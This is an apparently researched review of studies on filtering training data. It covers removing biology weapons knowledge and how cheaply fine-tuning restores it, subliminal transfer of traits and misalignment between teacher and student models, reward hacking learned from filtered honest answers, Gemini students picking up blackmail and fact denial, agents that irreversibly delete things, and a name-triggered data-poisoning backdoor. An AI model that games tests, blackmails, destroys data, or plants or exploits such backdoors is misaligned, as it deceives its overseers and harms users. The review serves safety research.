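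O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons expertise. The longest of the four answers is correct 46% of the time, so a model can score well without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself. The models trained on filtered data did no better than guessing on this version.

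Filtering didn't noticeably reduce general ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested common sense, reading comprehension, 53 school and university subjects outside biology, and high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. This makes sense for a test of unrelated knowledge, but side effects are most likely on questions like a medical student's about viruses. They also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

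In another of their experiments, the models received 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a research paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so they could still read and use technical biology they had not memorised. This limits how broad the damage from filtering could be, which is reassuring for a developer worried about side effects, but it also means that someone with a search tool can supply the missing facts.

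The researchers also tried to fill the gap with false information by adding biology papers, rewritten to be incorrect, to the midtraining data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. Models can't learn correct facts from false papers, so the researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with biology vocabulary to guess better.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar pattern with a weaker effect. Their weapons filter, with the small fine-tuned model working alone, lowered accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

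(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

At the same threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology. The chemistry and biology result is useful because stricter thresholds did most of their harm there. The mathematics results were noisy, with some thresholds raising the score and others lowering it. The small remaining margin above chance also makes the test less informative than it sounds, since a model that knows little about weapons to begin with has little to lose.

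Neither study tested whether the filtered model could tell a dangerous question about biology from a harmless one. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to hold conversations, so they had no refusals to measure, and Chen and colleagues tested knowledge and general skills. A model that can't explain how to make a pathogen more infectious might also fail to notice when a user is asking for help doing it.

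### Why facts and behaviour may differ

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why their results conflict with those on toxicity. A technical fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a filter can remove nearly every source of it. Being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from ordinary language. On this view, filtering can keep a model from learning facts but can't reliably prevent bad behaviour, and it may even remove the examples the model would need to behave well.

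This explanation fits the studies by Longpre, Li and Maini and their colleagues. It fits *Alignment Pretraining* less well, because removing text about AI did change how that paper's models behaved. But filtering had a much smaller effect than adding good examples, so the explanation may still hold as a rule of thumb about which method works better.

The studies also use different measures of success. The knowledge studies tested whether a model had lost an ability, while the toxicity studies tested whether it could still recognise or control toxicity. A filter could do well by the first measure and badly by the second on the same topic. Longpre and colleagues observed this for toxicity, where the same filters reduced both toxic output and the ability to identify it. A comparable test for weapons knowledge would fine-tune a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same set of dangerous and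 harmless requests, then compare how well they classify new ones.

### How easily someone can fill the gap

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a gap in its knowledge protects the public only as long as the gap is hard to fill. Researchers call resistance to this kind of retraining tamper resistance. Earlier safeguards, applied after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on weapons-related biology papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), and the models still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the other safeguard they tested.

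Ten thousand steps of further training are not expensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50. Obtaining suitable documents may be the greater obstacle, since building the WMDP questions and the accompanying document collections cost more than $200,000. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with a relevant passage in the prompt.

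Maiwald and colleagues then measured how difficult recovery was in models trained on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and removed different sets of viral proteins from the data. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the entries). The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%).

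The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23. Filtering therefore blocked most of the improvement that larger models would have made on viral proteins, with almost no effect on their improvement elsewhere.

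The two largest filtered models were slightly better than their unfiltered counterparts, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

The filter's effect varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, it lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. Retroviruses account for more than half of the total loss across 31 viral experiments, and they are the only family for which the researchers are confident there was any loss. They are also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, so there was more ability to lose.

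When the filter removed only some viral families, the model became worse mainly at those, and training on other viruses did little to make up for the loss. Training on harmless data can still restore some of the lost ability. After fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, the filtered 3-billion-parameter model's correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, and its correlation remained 0.091 higher.

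Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all the ability lost to filtering. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding the proteins, but most of them are in public databases.

Fine-tuning a model with 650 million parameters until it caught up on viral proteins raised its prediction loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. That increase is larger than the filter's own effect on those proteins, which was at most 0.008 in either direction, but far smaller than the viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that the fine-tuning closed. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between model sizes are uncertain. The models also trained for less than a third as many steps as the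 original versions, and the viral gap was still growing when training stopped.

A model may still have some of the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove. Scale, a company that supplies data for AI, and academic partners studied Evo 2, an open DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. They report that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. Maiwald and colleagues, discussing other work on Evo 2, point out that nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter weakened it in the first place.

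*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) argues mathematically that a model is not necessarily tamper-resistant just because it lacks information. Two versions of a model can have different parameter values but produce exactly the same outputs. They contain the same information, but further training can change one much faster than the other. A guarantee based only on information would have to hold for the version that changes fastest, and the researchers construct an example that contains no information about the removed material but still learns it in a single step.

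A model can retain all the information about a harmful example and still be slow to relearn it. For example, a model might have one parameter, which starts at 0. One harmful example has the target +1 or −1, and every safe example has the target 0. Each update moves the parameter a tenth of the way to the current target. The harmful example moves it to +0.1 or −0.1, and 20 safe examples then shrink it to about +0.012 or −0.012. The parameter's sign still identifies the harmful target exactly, but its value is almost as far from that target as it was at the start.

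Rosati and colleagues applied the argument to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote the models' parameters without changing their outputs, and could make the filtered model learn about as fast as the unfiltered one, or make the unfiltered one the slower of the two. They conclude that the original tamper resistance was an artefact of how the parameters were written. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they used short attacks of 293 updates and repeated each three times. O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, and rewriting the parameters may matter less over a longer attack.

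## Why a trait can survive the removal of every visible example of it

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, for instance to make a cheaper version of the teacher. This process is called distillation. In several experiments, the student picked up an unwanted trait from the teacher even though researchers had deleted every answer that showed the trait before training. The remaining answers looked harmless to people and to automatic checks.

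A trait that survives the removal of every visible example shows a limit on what removal can achieve. Its survival would be a side effect only if the removal created or strengthened the trait.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that broke a strict format, which left only numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl far more often than the original model did.

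*Nature* published a later version of the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Cloud and colleagues call it subliminal learning when a student picks up a trait from data whose content is unrelated to it.

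The effect also appeared with computer code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning, and it extended to harmful traits. Students trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

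In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters may have missed some hints of the trait. Cloud and colleagues had looked for such hints by asking language models to classify the data, showing a model examples in its prompt, and reading many examples themselves, but none of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with which trait.

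Students built on other models provide better evidence that the preference doesn't depend on a hint about owls that any reader could in principle understand. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the preference to students based on the same model but not to students based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Any capable student should be able to learn from such a hint. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same partly trained model.

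### Why training on numbers can change a preference

A model uses the same parameters for everything it does, so a change that gives it a preference for owls also slightly changes the numbers it outputs. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is u, and the number it outputs is u + v. Raising u to 1 turns it into a teacher that prefers owls and outputs 1 instead of 0. A student that starts from the original values is then trained to output 1. Because u and v affect the number equally, training raises them equally and stops when both reach 0.5. The student now outputs the right number and has half the teacher's preference for owls, although nothing in its training mentioned owls.

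A student with a different internal structure changes differently when trained on the same data. Suppose its liking for owls is also u, but the number it writes is v − u. Learning to write 1 takes it to u = −0.5 and v = 0.5, so it likes owls less than before.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, a single, small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The reason is easiest to see when training reduces the squared difference between their outputs. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that produced the teacher, and J a matrix that records how sensitive the outputs are to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ, and the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ measures how far the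 two changes agree:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

This squared length is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the condition for a step to bring the student closer to the teacher. A step δ changes the squared distance between them by ‖δ‖² − 2δ·Δ, so the distance shrinks if δ·Δ is positive and the step is small enough. In the owl example, a first step of 0.1 in both parameters changes the squared distance by 0.02 − 0.2 = −0.18.

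This also explains why filtering has so little effect. Deleting examples changes which outputs J describes, but each remaining example still adds a squared length to the sum, so filtering can make the sum smaller but can't make it negative.

The theorem covers only one training step, and it doesn't establish whether the student moves far enough to behave differently. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the agreement might disappear later in training, and reports evidence from a small image classifier that it lasts. The experiment was introduced by Cloud and colleagues, whose student learned to recognise handwritten digits by training only to match some extra outputs of the teacher's network that had no assigned meaning. During this training, the student saw no digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the ten digit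 classes.

### What the student learns, and how easily the effect breaks

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside two small open models. Telling a model that it loves cats shifts its internal activations in roughly the same direction whatever it is working on. The teacher's average shift was closely aligned with the shift that fine-tuning on its numbers produced in the student. Adding the student's shift to an untouched model made that model favour the animal. Undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing its numbers, a student trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

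Their account also predicts which preferences will transfer. For 16 animals, they measured how much the shift alone could change a model's stated favourite. The shift had no effect in Qwen2.5 for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. On this account, transfer between different models fails because the shift that makes a model favour cats also changes its choice of numbers in ways that depend on its internal structure. Only a student model closely related to the teacher can therefore learn the shift from those numbers.

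The signal is also easy to destroy. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the signal depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly removed the effect. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within the replies or paraphrasing the text also destroys the signal.

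In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the method of fine-tuning. LoRA is a common method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Developers set the size of this addition with a number called the rank. The researchers tried to pass on a preference for wolves, which the model named 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all of the model's parameters instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the model's instructions. At rank 32, leaving out the standard opening instruction used in fine-tuning reduced the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

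Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Blank and colleagues likewise saw preferences transfer only with LoRA. Both groups used small open models, though. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results by fine-tuning GPT models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses. A large dataset may also make up for a weak signal. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues that hidden traits become easier to detect in a student model as teacher-written data increases.

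### A habit of deleting things

A favourite animal is a simple trait, which Cloud and colleagues listed as a limitation. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a more dangerous trait in agents, models that act by calling software tools. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something, then had it carry out 400 tasks, such as reading files and writing reports, that gave it no reason to delete anything. Their filter removed every record of these tasks that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns, such as words that begin with "delet" or "purg".

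The student then received 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. Dang and colleagues trained another student from a teacher that had learned the same 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of deletions, and found that distillation itself affects these choices. This general effect disappeared in a second test, where agents could investigate before acting and their actions had consequences, but the habit remained. The student of the deleting teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

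Students also chose destructive actions more often than their original models when the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model. The original account of subliminal learning wouldn't predict this result. Distillation in general might have caused it, or the records may have contained ordinary clues that the filter's word patterns didn't match.

### Correct answers reached by suspect reasoning

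A filter can also remove every bad answer but keep the thinking that leads to them. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed this with reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's stated measure without doing what was wanted. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by cheating, with a special rule for that case.

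They produced their training data in three steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and had it attempt each problem ten times. With this instruction, it cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. They selected honest answers and removed any remaining cheats. A language model did most of the judging, and a manual check caught two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
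3. They deleted the instruction to cheat and fine-tuned the model on the problems and the honest answers.

The resulting model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the same procedure made the model cheat less. The increase therefore came from pairing the honest answers with a prompt that no longer gave any reason for the thinking they contained, not from the honest answers alone.

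The answers included the model's reasoning, but the filter had judged only the final programs. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model considered a workaround to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct program. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction to cheat. When the model is trained on them without that instruction, it learns to have them unprompted, and it may act on them on another problem. An inoculation prompt does the opposite, adding an explicit instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training.

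To check whether subliminal learning could explain the result, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot before this training. But every model cheated more when trained without the instruction than with it. The effect also appeared in models that hadn't written the data, so at least part of it probably came from the readable content of the reasoning. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the data, and subliminal learning may have added to it there.

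The researchers also report that the filtered data led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on cheats alone. This is less alarming than it sounds because, as one reader of the post pointed out, the ordinary training kept the instruction to cheat, so that model could learn to cheat only when told to. When Azarbal and colleagues deleted the instruction and trained on cheats alone, the model cheated most of all. This suggests that removing the cheats from the data reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

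The experiment is small, and the researchers saw the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train a model on the final programs without the reasoning. That would be the most direct test of their explanation, because most of the increase should disappear if the reasoning is responsible. They don't believe this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

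### Google DeepMind's search for the cause

The experiments so far used teachers and prompts that researchers had set up to produce a trait. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) studied traits that had arisen unplanned in the company's Gemini models. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example prompts and answers. In the preceding post in the series, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team had found that Gemini models behaved much the same on safety tests after this stage as the finished products did. The examples used in this stage are therefore a natural place to filter, but the team found that filtering them often works surprisingly badly.

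The researchers considered seven explanations, which fall into three groups:

- The teacher's answers may carry the trait. They could contain versions of it too mild to detect, or pass it on subliminally. They could teach the student that it is Gemini, so that it copies what it read about Gemini during pretraining. Or the answers as a whole could suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait.
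- The prompts may be responsible. They might not cover the situations where the trait appears, which leaves the model to fall back on habits from pretraining. Or the mere presence of certain prompts could make the model generalise strangely, however good the answers are.
- Pretraining may have fixed the trait so firmly that any fine-tuning data would produce it.

They studied three traits. To measure negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure date confusion, they used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model doubted that it was 2026. For the third trait, they put the model in a highly contrived scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail.

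When many examples support a trait, deleting data is a poor way to find its cause, because any large enough group of the rest can still produce it. So the team swapped the answers instead. It took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that showed neither date confusion nor blackmail. It fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts several times, each time with answers from a different source. One set was the original answers in Olmo's data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

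The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts. Its scores also tended to follow the teacher's when Kimi or GLM wrote the answers, so the result was not a quirk of Olmo's data. The prompts and pretraining stayed the same while the answers changed, which is evidence against either being the main cause of these two traits.

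Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's. With Olmo's prompts, it hardly depended on which model had written the answers. It may come from something in Gemini's prompts or from the answers to them, but the team did not investigate further.

### Replacing answers compared with dropping them

The team then looked for the prompts that mattered. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer or the one from Olmo's data mentioned a date. The team trained students on different combinations of answers to these prompts and to the other 9,266.

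| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| Olmo data | Gemini | No |
| Prompts dropped | Gemini | Yes |
| Gemini | Olmo data | Yes |
| Prompts dropped | Olmo data | No |

Replacing about 7% of the answers removed the trait, while dropping the prompts for those answers had almost no effect. The same was true for blackmail and the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play.

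The researchers' explanation is that neighbouring behaviour "leaks in" to fill the gap. After the 734 prompts are removed, the student still has 9,266 answers in Gemini's manner, but none that show how to treat a date. When a prompt involves a date, the student does what an assistant with that manner would do. Replacing the removed answers with answers from the Olmo data gives the student a different example to follow. The team also notes that replacing an answer changes a model more than deleting one does, so part of the difference may come from the size of the intervention.

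The evidence is clearer for dates than for role-play. None of the other groups of prompts that the team swapped affected date confusion more than expected from the number of swapped answers, but almost all of them affected blackmail. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, but the role-play prompts can't be the only source.

Blackmail also increased when a much smaller group of answers came from Gemini. The group covered 89 prompts from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, for which Gemini's answer or the one in the Olmo data was a refusal. The other 9,911 prompts kept Olmo's answers, so Gemini's made up less than 1% of the data. A filter for blackmail would not normally remove a refusal.

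### Which explanation fits

Subliminal learning in its original form probably didn't cause the Gemini results, because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, started from different parameters. The students also showed less date confusion than the teacher but more blackmail, so they weren't simply copying it. Another theory is that the student learns it is Gemini and adopts everything that goes with that. This theory also fits the results poorly, at least in its simplest form, because the three traits responded differently to the same changes.

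The experiments can't separate the two remaining explanations. The answers left after filtering may contain mild versions of the trait, or together they may suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of answers from Gemini. The researchers take this as mild evidence for the second explanation, but many mild examples, each adding a little, would produce the same rise.

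Other work suggests that a shared starting point isn't always necessary. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that hidden sentiment can pass between model families despite data-level defences.

A follow-up to the Gemini study reproduced its main findings with models that anyone can download, pairing teacher and student models from different companies. Google's Gemma 4 blackmailed in nearly every run of a similar test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super rarely did at first, but it blackmailed more often after training on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts.

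| Nemotron's training on the 20,000 prompts | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All answers from Gemma | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts dropped | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by a Qwen model | 8.7% |

The transfer doesn't always happen. A smaller Qwen model that trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed in at most 1% of runs.

Stricter filtering did little to stop a Qwen model from picking up negative emotion from Gemma 3's answers. After a language model removed the 1,011 answers in which it detected any negative emotion, the Qwen model trained on the rest still showed some, averaging 0.68 out of 10, much lower than Gemma 3's score. Judging the answers several times and removing all 1,988 that were flagged at least once lowered the average only to 0.63, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

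In the clearest case, which concerned censorship, the teacher for a small Llama model was a Qwen model that often denied documented facts about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. A filter for sensitive Chinese topics removed only four of the 20,000 training examples. After training, the student denied about 35% of the facts in a test, up from 1% before. Adding 660 questions on those topics lowered the rate to about 5% when the answers were honest ones from another model, and raised it to 48% when they came from the Qwen teacher. The filtered topics were too rare in the original data to have been the source of the denials, but other political content may have been.

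### When leaving data out creates a trait

The trait came from the teacher, and the filter left it about as strong as before, so none of these results is a side effect of filtering. Dropping the role-play prompts changed Nemotron's blackmail rate by 0.4 percentage points, far less than the variation between training runs, whose rates ranged from 21% to 31%.

In two of the earlier experiments, filtering could have had a real side effect. A reader of the reward-hacking post suggested that the filter might push the model towards cheating. On problems where cheating is hard, a model may talk about cheating without doing it. If the filter removes the problems where the model tends to cheat, the remaining data still contains that talk, and the model learns from it. Azarbal and colleagues replied that they had picked honest answers from ten attempts at each problem, so they often kept the problems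 where the model tends to cheat too. This makes the reader's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In the experiment with destructive agents, the filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 records in the three main training runs, but at least 397 of the records from the control teachers. Dang and colleagues warn that checking examples one at a time can miss a signal that the filter creates in the collection as a whole. A word filter could create such a signal by removing records in which an agent decides *not* to delete a file, because they contain the same word as the destructive records. The student would lose examples of restraint along with examples of the habit.

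Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, showed that leaving data out can create a preference even when there is no teacher model to pass one on. They generated nearly 20,000 lists of numbers with an ordinary random number generator and trained a small Llama model to predict them. For each number, they estimated how far training on it would push the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists, but left some of the numbers out of the loss. The table shows how often the new model named the elephant, which the original model did 17% of the time.

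| Share of numbers ignored | Numbers that push hardest against the elephant | Numbers chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 18–21% |
| 10% | 50% | 18–21% |
| 27% | 80% | 18–21% |
| 50% | 92% | 18–21% |
| 90% | 83% | 18–21% |

Ignoring the numbers that push *towards* the elephant had the opposite effect, and at 10% the model named it only 1% of the time. The method also raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, though it barely worked for polar bears.

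The random column rules out the amount of data as an explanation. Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works, but the results fit the earlier account of how examples that pull a model in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring the numbers that pull one way leaves nothing to offset those that pull the other way. No single number is a bad example, and someone who inspected the remaining lists would find only random numbers.

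A developer is unlikely to cause such a strong effect by accident. Long and Paulo chose the numbers for their influence on one particular answer, and ordinary quality or safety filters aren't designed to select on that basis. The numbers also have to be chosen for the specific model. The most effective ones differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed or data order. When the researchers estimated each number's influence using the original model instead of one already trained on the lists, ignoring the numbers that pushed against the answer "elephant" raised the rate of that answer to only 25–28%.

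## How the effect of an example depends on the data left beside it

Filters that score examples one at a time assume that each example has a fixed effect on the model, whatever else is in the dataset. If this were true, a developer could delete the harmful examples and keep the rest without considering how they combine. Methods for estimating influence often make this assumption explicit. According to *Simfluence* (2023) and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), these methods usually score a group of examples by adding its members' individual scores.

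Adding up the effects of individual examples gives the wrong total when the examples are near-duplicates. Suppose either of two almost identical penguin photos is enough to raise a model's accuracy on penguins by 10 points. Adding up their separate gains predicts a gain of 20 points from including both, but the real gain is 10. For deletion, the sum is too small instead. Deleting either photo alone doesn't change accuracy, so the sum predicts no change from deleting both, but accuracy would fall by 10 points. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

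Two kinds of examples can also have an effect together that neither has alone. A filter that tests each kind separately will miss this effect.

### A backdoor that appears only after dilution

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found such a case using lists of numbers. They told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. They kept only replies in a strict list format, so the training data contained no German. The replies they kept were the poisoned examples, and the name Michael was the trigger. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name.

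The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on different combinations of these lists and asked the resulting models ten everyday questions, such as a request for a short story. The setup is a form of subliminal learning with an added trigger. The table shows how often the models answered in German when the question included the name Michael.

| Training data | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
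| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000, trained for as many steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| The same 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72% |

Models trained on the mixture still answered everyone else in English. The second and third rows rule out longer training as the explanation. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% when the researchers added clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones.

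In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. Models trained on only clean or only poisoned lists gave no German answers. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. The exact peak is uncertain, because a second set of runs gave 36.7% at that share and peaked at 46% when 35% of the lists were poisoned.

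The effect depends on the trigger. Removing the names from every example in nine versions of the experiment reduced German answers to 0% in all nine, including versions that had exceeded 90% with the names.

The effect of an example also depends on what the clean examples look like. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists, the model never answered in German. When they replaced only half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replacement answers.

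Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger. Clean data does not generally have this effect. Anthropic and its partners found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor during pretraining, however much clean data surrounded them. In other studies that Clarke and colleagues review, clean data weakened the poison's effect. In their own experiments, Gemma learned the German habit without any clean lists once it had about 50,000 poisoned ones, so for that model dilution mattered only at intermediate amounts of poison.

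### How clean examples point to the trigger

In every poisoned list, either the task of continuing numbers or the name Michael could explain the German habit. Poisoned lists alone contain no evidence about which one matters. Clean lists have the task but neither the name nor the habit, so adding them to the training data rules out the task and leaves the name as the explanation.

Clarke and colleagues express this idea with ridge regression, a method that predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features while keeping the weights small. Here y is the amount of the trait in a response, u is the size of the task feature, and v is the size of the trigger feature. The method chooses the weights that minimise

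Σ(y − w_task·u − w_trigger·v)² + λ(w_task² + w_trigger²)

The first part is the prediction error, summed over the examples. The second is a penalty for large weights, which represents the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model.

Suppose the task feature has size 3, the trigger feature has size 1, and the penalty λ is 1. There are 100 poisoned examples, all with y = 1. The trigger feature alone could fit them with a weight of 1, at a penalty of 1. The task feature alone would need a weight of 1/3 because it is larger, at a penalty of 1/9. To fit the examples with the smallest penalty, the model uses both, with a weight of about 0.30 on the task feature and about 0.10 on the trigger feature. Together they predict 3 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.10 = 1, with nine tenths coming from the task feature.

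If we now add 900 clean examples, with the task feature at 3, the trigger feature at 0 and y = 0, the old weights predict 0.9 for each of them instead of 0. The task's weight therefore falls almost to zero, and the trigger's weight rises to about 0.99 to fit the poisoned examples.

An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the response depends only on the trigger's weight. The response shows 10% of the trait in the first case and 99% in the second, although the poisoned examples are the same in both. The 900 clean examples alone would give the trigger a weight of 0, so adding the separate effects of the poisoned and clean examples predicts 10% for the mixture rather than the observed 99%.

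The general formula for the trigger's share of the trait is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c are the penalty divided by the squared size of the task feature and of the trigger feature, here 1/9 and 1. The value q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The table shows L for 100 poisoned examples and q = 1.

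| Clean examples | L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 900 | 0.99 |

A language model needs far more clean examples than this, because a name is a much weaker feature relative to the task. But the formula reproduces the pattern of the experiments. Unrelated data has no effect, because q = 0 removes n_c from the formula. Clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), so a very small number of poisoned examples stays harmless no matter how much clean data is added. In a dataset of fixed size, L peaks when half or less of the data is poisoned.

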